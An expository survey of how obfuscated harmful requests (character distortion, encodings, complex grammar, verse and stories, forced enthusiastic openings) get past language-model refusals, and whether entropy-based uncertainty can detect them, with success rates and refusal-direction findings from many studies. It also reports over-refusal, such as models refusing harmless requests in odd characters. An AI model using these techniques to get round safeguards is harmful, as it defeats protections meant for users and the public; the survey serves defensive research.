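# Obfuscated harmful requests and the uncertainty of large language models

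## What is an obfuscated request, and what does it mean for a language model to be uncertain?

An obfuscated request is one whose wording, grammar, spelling, style or encoding someone has changed without changing what it asks for. Attackers obfuscate requests to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model that refuses a harmful request in plain words sometimes answers it in another form. Researchers have also begun to look for signs of obfuscation in the model's own probabilities. Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*, reported that one open-source model became more uncertain when prompts had been manipulated, and Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, used uncertainty to detect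 such prompts. Whether this method can work depends a good deal on which kind of uncertainty is measured, and researchers use the word for several different quantities.

### Tokens, training and refusal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "Bake the bread in a hot", the model will give most of the probability to "oven" and a little to "pan" or "kitchen". A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers adjust the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet.

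Pre-training gives a model many abilities, including some that its developers don't want it to use, so they train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes both techniques as ways to curb harmful outputs. Safety training is the part of this further training that makes a model refuse, or decline to help. The model generates a refusal in the same way as any other output. After safety training, tokens that open a sentence like "I can't help with that" become probable when the prompt resembles the harmful requests in the training examples.

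Many systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers for harmful content. NIST defines a jailbreak as a user's prompt intended to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs, including refusal. Obfuscation is one way to build a jailbreak. Other jailbreaks state the request plainly but surround it with role-play or instructions never to refuse.

### Two kinds of obfuscation

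Someone can obfuscate a request through fluent rewording or surface distortion. Fluent rewording uses complex syntax, rare synonyms or a different literary style, but the result is still ordinary, readable language. For example, "How do I bake bread?" could become "By what procedure might one turn flour, water and yeast into a loaf fit for the table?" Surface distortion alters the characters or encodes the whole text, so that the result no longer looks like ordinary language. The same request could become "H0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d?"

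NIST uses a finer division, with categories for special encoding, character transformation, word transformation and prompt-level transformation. The first two are surface distortion. Word transformation is only partly so, because it includes synonyms, which stay readable, as well as altered word forms, which do not. Translation into a less common language, which NIST places at the prompt level, is hard to classify because it is fluent to anyone who speaks the language but may be very unusual input for the model. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, uses the term more broadly. It includes instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or an image file, often to keep a human from seeing the text at all.

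People can send unusual text without bad intentions. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, points out that ordinary users send models emojis, slang and abbreviations, that programmers paste in encoded strings, and that text copied from websites can carry invisible characters. *ObfusQAte* (2025) obfuscated harmless factual questions to test how well models handled them. Any detector that reacts to unusual text will also react to harmless inputs like these.

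A model can also fail to refuse because it could not make out the request. Maddula therefore sorts answers into four outcomes. Harmful compliance means the model understood a harmful request and gave usable help with it, even if a warning came first. A safe response shows understanding but gives no such help. Comprehension failure covers answers to a different task, answers that treat a harmful request as harmless, and complaints that legible text is illegible. Empty or garbled output is classed as indeterminate. If a model answers the distorted bread question with advice on buying a bicycle, it has neither refused nor helped, but a study that counts only refusals would record a success for the attacker.

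### Measures of uncertainty

Write $p(t \mid c)$ for the probability that a model gives to token $t$ after the context $c$. The surprisal of a token is

$$s(t) = -\ln p(t \mid c).$$

A token with probability 0.90 has a surprisal of 0.11, and a token with probability 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.00. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. Surprisal concerns the one token that appeared. Token entropy concerns the whole distribution at that position, and equals the surprisal one should expect on average:

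$$H(c) = -\sum_t p(t \mid c)\,\ln p(t \mid c).$$

Suppose "oven" has probability 0.90, "pan" 0.05 and "kitchen" 0.05. The three terms are 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150, which add up to an entropy of 0.39 nats. Four equally likely options give $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. Entropy is zero when one option has probability 1, and it is highest, at the logarithm of the number of options, when all options are equally likely.

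Tokens are often fragments of words, so entropy at one token is not the same as uncertainty about a word. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) used the entropy of a word's most uncertain fragment as the entropy of the whole word. Surface distortion makes this problem worse, because an odd spelling tends to break into more fragments than a normal one.

Perplexity turns the average surprisal of a text of $L$ tokens into a more intuitive number:

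$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} s(t_i)\right).$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, their average surprisal is 1.26 and their perplexity is about 3.5, as if the model were choosing among three or four equally likely options at each step. A high perplexity means that the text is unusual for that model.

First-token confidence is the simplest measure of all. It is the probability of the likeliest first token of the answer to a prompt $x$:

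$$C_1(x) = \max_t\, p(t \mid x).$$

In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) tested the same quantity at every position of an answer and called it "maximum likelihood". Computing it only at the first position takes one step of the model and doesn't require a finished answer.

Whole answers need more work. The probability of an answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its surprisal is the sum of theirs. Predictive entropy is the entropy over all possible answers. Nobody can list them all, and researchers estimate it by sampling $N$ answers $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$ from the model and averaging their surprisals:

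$$PE(x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\ln p(y \mid x) \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p\!\left(y^{(n)} \mid x\right).$$

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, warn that rare answers with very large surprisals dominate this average, which makes the estimate difficult. Length is the other trouble. An answer of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a surprisal of 1.05, while 100 such tokens add up to 10.5, although the model was equally sure at every step. Length-normalised predictive entropy divides each answer's surprisal by its number of tokens $L_n$ before averaging:

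$$PE_{\text{norm}}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_n}\ln p\!\left(y^{(n)} \mid x\right).$$

Kuhn and colleagues observe that correcting for length assumes expected uncertainty does not depend on length, but longer answers are sometimes more uncertain. This matters in practice for refusals, because a refusal may take one sentence while a bread recipe takes a whole page.

All these measures treat two sentences as different answers even when they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, is meant to remove that defect. The method samples several answers and then compares them with a smaller language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. If each of two answers follows from the other in the context of the question, they go into the same cluster. On 300 answers that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand, this test was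 right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. The method then adds up the probabilities within each cluster $k$ and takes the entropy over clusters:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_k p(k \mid x)\ln p(k \mid x), \qquad p(k \mid x) = \sum_{y \in k} p(y \mid x).$$

Their example is the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, entropy and semantic entropy are both 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", ordinary entropy stays at 0.94 but semantic entropy falls to 0.33, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9.

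The names of uncertainty measures vary between papers. Dentan and colleagues use "predictive entropy" for what most others call token entropy, and compute it over only the most likely candidates, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages token entropy over all positions of an answer and reserves "predictive entropy" for whole sampled outputs. Raw values from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that probabilities are not always available for closed-source models. Without them, an outsider can only sample answers and count how often each occurs.

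### What a model can be uncertain about

The first kind of uncertainty is about the prompt's text. Surprisal and perplexity, computed over the prompt, measure how unusual that text is to the model. "H0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d?" would score high on both even if the model's answer were entirely predictable.

A model can also spread its probability over different wordings of an answer. Token entropy and predictive entropy capture this uncertainty, much of which is harmless, as when "Preheat the oven" competes with "First, heat the oven". Semantic entropy comes closest to measuring uncertainty about the answer's meaning, but it was developed on short factual questions. For an open request, such as one for a bread recipe, it may be high even when nothing is wrong, because recipes for sourdough and soda bread differ in meaning but are both good answers.

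A model can also be uncertain about whether to refuse. To estimate this uncertainty, one can sample many answers, find the share $r$ that are refusals, and compute the entropy $-r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. First-token confidence is often used instead, but it is not very reliable. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 to "I" (as the start of "I can't help with that"), 0.45 to "Sorry" and 0.05 to "Sure". First-token confidence is only 0.50, and the entropy of the first token is 0.86 nats. But refusals have a total probability of 0.95, so the entropy of the decision is only 0.20 nats. Conversely, if "I" has a probability of 0.98 but leads about equally often to "I can't" and "I can certainly", first-token confidence is high even though the model is about as likely to comply as to refuse.

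### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the thing predicted, like the next roll of a fair die, and no amount of further study reduces it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the usual decomposition, which imagines many possible settings $\theta$ of the model's parameters:

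$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[H(y \mid x, \theta)\right] + I(y; \theta \mid x).$$

The expected entropy within each setting is the aleatoric part. The mutual information $I$, which measures how much predictions differ between settings, is the epistemic part. Estimating the epistemic part for a large model takes a great deal of compute because it requires many versions of the model, and most studies have just one.

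Token entropy from a single model therefore measures neither part on its own. In an example from Dentan and colleagues, a model that splits its probability between "699" and "499" when completing a price lacks a fact, whereas a split between "an" and "the" leaves only the phrasing open. The entropy can be identical in both cases. Taking account of meaning helps, but it does not settle which uncertainty to call epistemic and which aleatoric. Dentan and colleagues treat contradiction between candidate tokens as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, whereas *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy under one fixed model is, by the decomposition above, the aleatoric part.

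Obfuscation makes it even harder to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) counts disagreement between possible readings of a prompt as aleatoric, and a contorted sentence may well have several readings. But the model may also have been trained on too few such sentences, which would make its uncertainty epistemic. Either could explain a rise in entropy after obfuscation.

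Low entropy also doesn't show that an answer is right. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's output distribution and makes the model overconfident, meaning that its answers are correct less often than its displayed confidence implies. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse may therefore also shrink the differences in entropy that a detector would rely on.

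### Scoring a detector

A detector gives every prompt a score, for instance its predictive entropy, and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. Let $TP$ be the attacks it flags, $FN$ the attacks it misses, $FP$ the benign prompts it flags and $TN$ the benign prompts it lets through. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

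If a detector flags 80 of 100 attacks and 50 of 1,000 benign prompts, its recall is 80%, its false-positive rate is 5%, and its precision is 62% (80 of 130). Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common attacks are in the test.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt, with ties counting half. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign prompts score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that benign prompts tend to score higher than attacks. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a signal with a respectable AUROC can still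 have poor recall at the low false-positive rates that a working service would need.

These measures were originally meant to spot wrong answers, and they make mistakes even on benign questions. Shi and colleagues used them to score answers from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to questions that require combining several facts. Semantic entropy, estimated from ten samples, reached an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.71 for token entropy and 0.70 for predictive entropy. On a set of yes/no questions, semantic and predictive entropy both reached 0.69. So when a wrong answer was paired with a right one, the wrong answer had the lower uncertainty score at least a quarter of the time.

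## Why would rewording a request change whether a model refuses it?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise what the prompt asks for and have learned to decline requests of that kind. Rewording could interfere with either. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, and much later work builds on them. They tested both on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, but had no access to the models' internals and called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still presents the two explanations as a hypothesis.

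### Mismatched generalisation

Pre-training covers text in many languages, styles and encodings, but safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples. Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can follow a prompt but hasn't learned to refuse it. Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant not to reveal how novels end, using only questions in everyday English. If a customer asks in the style of a Victorian letter, the assistant may understand the question and give the ending away, because it wasn't trained to refuse requests written that way.

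The explanation only works if the model can read the new form. Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests in a common text encoding to several models. GPT-3.5 Turbo misunderstood the request or went off topic in 91% of cases. GPT-4 could read the encoding. It gave on-topic answers to about a third of the requests and refused the rest, which suggests that its safety training had partly carried over. The more capable model therefore had a weakness that the less capable one lacked, and Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

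Translating a request can also change whether a model refuses it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three open models harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of them in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals rather than usable answers, so some of the drop may be because the models didn't understand the requests.

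An unfamiliar form can also make a model refuse more. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, and replaced their letters with look-alike characters. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. After the change, it refused 99% of each. Another model, Tülu-3-8B, behaved as mismatched generalisation predicts when given a different substitute alphabet. It could read the new characters, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 95% to 44%, and it refused only 6% of the harmless ones.

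More safety training helps models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it doesn't close the gap between plain and obfuscated text. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3 released from successive stages of its training, measuring how much more often each version refused harmful requests than harmless ones. Between the first stage and the last, this difference rose from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in text with look-alike characters. The gap between the two forms barely changed, from 35 points to 34.

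### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Wei and colleagues point to the reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. In simplified form, it maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\ln \pi(z)].$$

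Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $R$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalises $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_0$, the model before reinforcement learning, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text $z$. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much these two terms count. So even during safety training, the model loses some reward if refusing takes it too far from its earlier behaviour.

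Wei and colleagues tested an attack that asks the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, and developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic opening, so once the model has written the phrase, it tends to answer the request. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of the harmful requests under this attack, compared with 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting.

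Competing objectives explain this sort of jailbreak better than they explain obfuscation. A Victorian letter about a novel, for example, contains no instruction that conflicts with refusing. But attackers often surround distorted text with instructions to decode it and respond, and those instructions may matter more than the distortion. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by putting unaltered text inside the same instructions. The instructions alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the altered characters accounted for nearly all of the effect. A test that compares only plain requests with complete attacks can't show whether the instructions or the distortion caused the change.

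### Distance from the aligned region

Steindl and colleagues explain this more generally by picturing the prompts seen in safety training as a region inside which the model reliably refuses. Replacing a common word with a rare one, or adding a clause, moves a prompt further out, until the model answers. They argue that because the training relies on examples, some prompt will always lie far enough outside the region for the model to answer it.

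Steindl and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition. They illustrate it with a drawing and did not measure how far any prompt had moved from the training examples. Their experiment measured predictive entropy on three requests under one kind of attack, which can show that entropy rose but not that distance caused the rise. The explanation is similar to mismatched generalisation, but it leaves open whether the model still understands the prompt. It also doesn't easily account for Llama's response to look-alike characters. If distance from the training examples always led to acceptance, these characters should have made Llama refuse less, but they made it refuse more.

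### What the activations reveal

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the step that fails. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

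$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

If the averages were $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the difference would be $(2, 0)$, and only the first number would separate the two groups. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the difference is calculated the same way. In each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found one such direction that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

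Arditi and colleagues also examined a meaningless string that, when placed after a harmful request, stopped a small model from refusing. The string reduced activity along the refusal direction almost to the level of a harmless request, and parts of the model that normally attend to the request attended to the string instead. They tested only one string on one model, and they caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

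Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unanswerable questions, and found clearly different directions for them. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that families of directions can control refusal. A single direction is therefore effective for controlling refusal, though it doesn't fully describe it.

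A model may recognise harm separately from refusing, which matters for obfuscation. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last of the fixed tokens that the chat software adds after it. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations at the first position mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and those at the second mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. The researchers then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "certainly" or "no" as the possible answers. When they shifted the activations for a harmless request in the direction associated with harmfulness, the answer tended to change from "no" to "certainly". Shifting them in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at "no",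 so the model could be pushed towards refusing a request without treating it as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues then found that jailbreaks using meaningless suffixes or ready-made templates lowered the refusal signal but sometimes left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewording sometimes also reversed the harmfulness signal, as if the request were harmless. This was the closest of their attacks to fluent rewording, but they did not test complicated syntax or encoded text.

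Aziz and colleagues used a similar method to explain the failures in less common languages. A harmfulness direction derived from ten widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. But the harmful requests scored lower than they did in English, and fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. Adding the direction restored many refusals. So safety training in these models may have failed to generalise the link between recognition and refusal, rather than recognition itself. This doesn't fully explain the failures, because Qwen2.5-7B often still answered after Aziz and colleagues had correctly identified a request as harmful and added the direction.

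A model has to be able to read a request to recognize that it is harmful. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a model trained to read five unusual ciphers. After that training, an existing classifier of the model's activations could detect harmful intent in the enciphered text without being retrained.

The ability to produce harmful answers also seems to be separable from a model's other abilities. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers under jailbreaks became much rarer, while most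 other abilities suffered little. Parameters identified from one type of harm, such as malicious software, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks.

Orgad and colleagues found this separation mainly in models that had been through safety training. They claim only that the parameters are necessary for harmful answers, not that the parameters are the whole mechanism. Their main tests bypassed refusal directly instead of rewording the request. Still, a model could recognise harm, fail to refuse and then answer, and its uncertainty might differ from that of a model that never noticed the harm.

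### Predictions about uncertainty

A model that recognises the harm but is pulled two ways should hesitate. Let $a$ be the strength of the push towards refusing and $b$ the strength of the push towards answering, and suppose for illustration that the probability of refusal is

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

For a plain request with $a - b = 3$, the model refuses 95% of the time, and the entropy of its decision is 0.19 nats. If obfuscation weakens $a$ until it equals $b$, the model refuses half the time and the entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69. If $b$ exceeds $a$ by 3, the model answers 95% of the time and the entropy returns to 0.19. Entropy is therefore highest for an attack that works about half the time, and an attack that nearly always works could leave it as low as it was for the plain request.

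If competing objectives make a model uncertain whether to refuse, and the model tends to continue whatever response it has begun, most of the uncertainty should appear in the first few tokens. The rest of the response could be quite predictable. Sampling responses to the same request repeatedly should then give a mixture of refusals and answers.

A model that fails to recognise the harm may answer confidently, just as the bookshop assistant would reply to the Victorian letter as readily as to a question about opening hours. Its uncertainty about whether to refuse would be low, and its uncertainty over the whole answer would be about the same as for a similar harmless request. Persuasive rewording should have this effect when it reverses the harmfulness signal, and a detector that flags high uncertainty would miss it.

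A model that cannot read a request should be confused, and its sampled answers should differ in meaning because it guesses differently each time. However, confusion doesn't always produce high entropy, because a model may have a standard reply for text it can't read. Mistral-7B could not decode one of the alphabets that Zhang and colleagues tried, and it refused every request written in it, harmful or harmless. They did not measure the model's probabilities, but refusing so uniformly doesn't look like hesitation. Where confusion does raise entropy, an entropy-based alarm may have few harmful answers to catch. Maddula found that encoding requests cut harmful compliance almost to zero, while comprehension failure rose sharply.

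## How often does obfuscation get a harmful answer out of a model?

Published success rates for obfuscated requests range from almost zero to more than 90%. They vary partly with the model and the kind of obfuscation, and partly with what researchers count as a success. Small models often cannot understand a request when its surface text is distorted. Fluent rewording keeps the request readable, and some large models have answered most of the harmful requests reworded this way.

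### Surface distortion

Maddula measured comprehension separately from refusal, which most other studies of obfuscation do not. A language model wrote 300 harmful requests for the study, 50 in each of six categories such as cybercrime, harassment and disinformation. A program then put every request into six altered forms, which made 2,100 prompts including the plain text. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered each prompt once, giving 10,500 responses. A simple rule labelled empty outputs and short refusals, and a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, sorted the rest into the four outcomes. Overall, 67.2% of responses were safe, 20.6% were comprehension failures, 11.7% were harmful compliance and 0.5% were indeterminate. The results differed greatly between forms:

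| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% |
| Emojis added | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% |
| Look-alike characters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% |
| Digits for letters | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% |
| Digits and look-alikes combined | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% |
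| Encoded text | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% |

None of the altered forms got more harmful answers than plain text did, but the reason for the drop varied. The models mostly failed to understand encoded requests, whereas they refused more often when requests contained invisible characters. Across the five models, 343 plain requests received a harmful answer. When the same requests were encoded, none did: 299 led to comprehension failure, 34 to a safe response and 10 to output that Maddula could not classify. With digits for letters, 26 still got a harmful answer, 242 led to comprehension failure and 67 to a safe response. With invisible characters, 240 still got a harmful answer, 102 got a safe one and only one led to comprehension failure.

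Some of the failures produced answers unrelated to the request. Mistral 7B generated a claim to have decoded a request about attacking a database, followed by a recipe for tomato sauce. Gemma 3 4B responded to a request about manufacturing chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

The pooled percentages mainly reflect one model, Mistral 7B, which produced 1,053 of the 1,232 harmful answers, or 85%. It complied with 91% of the plain requests, so obfuscation could not raise its rate much. The other four models together complied with 5.8% of plain requests, 6.4% of those with look-alike characters and less than 1% of those in every other form. Adding emojis raised Mistral's rate to 98.7% but cut Gemma 2 9B's from 12% to 0.3%, and safe responses accounted for that entire drop. The two Llama models complied with so few plain requests, 3.3% at most, that none of their changes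 was statistically significant.

The line between comprehension failure and the other outcomes is also uncertain. One person labelled 150 responses without seeing the automated labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 93 of the 100 responses drawn at random. On the three forms that confused the models most, however, this person confirmed only 19 of 29 comprehension failures. Of the other ten, six were safe, two indeterminate and two harmful. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but even a low rate would matter, because Nemotron labelled 2,048 responses to these forms as comprehension failures and only 74 counted as harmful. If 4% of those failures were really harmful answers, the number of harmful answers would more than double. Short refusals add to the uncertainty, because they count as safe responses even though they don't show that the model understood the request.

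Maddula used compressed versions of the five models, which may have made distorted text harder for them to read, and asked three of them to keep their answers to 75 words. Each model answered each prompt only once. The study included no harmless prompts for comparison, so it can't show whether the models had more trouble with distorted harmful requests than they would have had with distorted harmless ones.

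Larger models may behave differently because they can decode more of these requests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 440 unsafe instructions, using four kinds of encoding or cipher. Seven of the models followed far fewer instructions than in plain text, usually almost none, and often produced nonsense. GPT-4o followed 30% in plain text. Its rate rose by 12 and 16 percentage points with two of the encodings and fell by 20 and 30 with the other two. This fits the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that GPT-4 could decode an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. Maddula's near-zero rate for encoded text comes from small models and may not hold for larger ones.

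### Fluent rewording

Zhang, Pan and Yang (2023) studied fluent rewording early on, in *JADE*. Their program uses rules of grammar to make a question's sentence structure more complex, while preserving its meaning, until models give unsafe answers. A question about baking bread might become "What is the procedure by which dough that has been left to rise comes to be baked?" They tested eight open Chinese models, six commercial Chinese models and four commercial English ones. On average, the resulting questions drew unsafe answers about 70% of the time.

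Zhang, Pan and Yang kept questions because those questions had already drawn unsafe answers, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often complex grammar works in general. Similarly, a teacher who built an exam from questions that last year's class got wrong would learn little from the average mark about how hard the subject is.

Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every reworded instruction, whether or not it had worked before. The table gives the share of the 440 instructions that each model followed in plain text, and the change in percentage points when they were reworded:

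| Model | Plain text | Technical terms | Slang | Uncommon dialects | Phrased as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +19 | +12 | +14 | +2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +15 | +3 | +6 | −1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | +10 | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | +10 | +9 | +10 | −1 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | +17 | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35% | +13 | −4 | −1 | −8 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | +16 | −11 | 0 | −13 |
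| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | +8 | 0 | +12 | −11 |

Only technical terms raised the rate for every model, and by much less than JADE's 70% might suggest. Slang and dialect raised it for some models but not others, while phrasing the instruction as a question usually made refusal slightly more likely. Persuasion had a larger effect. GPT-4o's rate rose by 52 to 65 points when a prompt appealed to logic, evidence or authority, or misrepresented its purpose. But these prompts add an argument for answering, so they change more than the form of the request.

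The plain-text rates in this table look high partly because the benchmark is broad. Its 44 categories include legal advice, which most models give freely and many people would want them to give. Following one of the benchmark's instructions is therefore not always harmful compliance in Maddula's sense.

A larger effect appeared when researchers changed the literary form. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse. They then sent the prose and verse versions once each to 25 models from nine developers. Three of the 25 models also served as judges, and an answer counted as unsafe if at least two of the three labelled it so. The percentages of unsafe answers were:

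| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

This is stronger evidence than JADE's that rewording can weaken refusal, because each request appeared in both forms and nobody selected only the poems that worked. The title's claim that the effect is "universal" has less support, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers less often to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%), and GPT-5 nano barely changed. A model's developer predicted its vulnerability better than its size did, which suggests that developers can remove much of this weakness through training.

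Within some model families, the larger models were more vulnerable. GPT-5 nano gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the poems, GPT-5 mini to 3.7% and GPT-5 to 6.1%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to interpret the metaphors, or may refuse anything that looks unusual. Their labels can't separate these explanations, because a model that misreads the poem as a harmless description of baking gets the same "safe" label as one that detects the harmful request and refuses.

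The "unsafe" label is also broad. It covers both detailed instructions and any "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", so a compliant answer without useful content could qualify. Bisconti and colleagues believe their rates are probably a lower bound because they judged conservatively, but this is hard to reconcile with such a broad definition, or with their own remark that language models used as judges tend to call too many answers harmful. People labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers and, according to the paper, agreed strongly with the model judges.

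Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, which drew unsafe answers 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 and GPT-5 to two. A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), used stories instead and drew unsafe answers 71.3% of the time across 26 models. Models that had resisted poems were more vulnerable to stories. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe answers rose from 10% for the handwritten poems to 33% for stories, which was still the lowest of any model. OpenAI's models, which had been the most resistant to poems, ranged from 35% to 57%. A story adds a fictional setting as well as a different style, so the increase may not be due to style alone. The models that resisted seldom pointed out the harmful content, so the researchers suspected that these models were being cautious about an odd prompt without recognising the harmful request.

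### Repeated attempts

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt works independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

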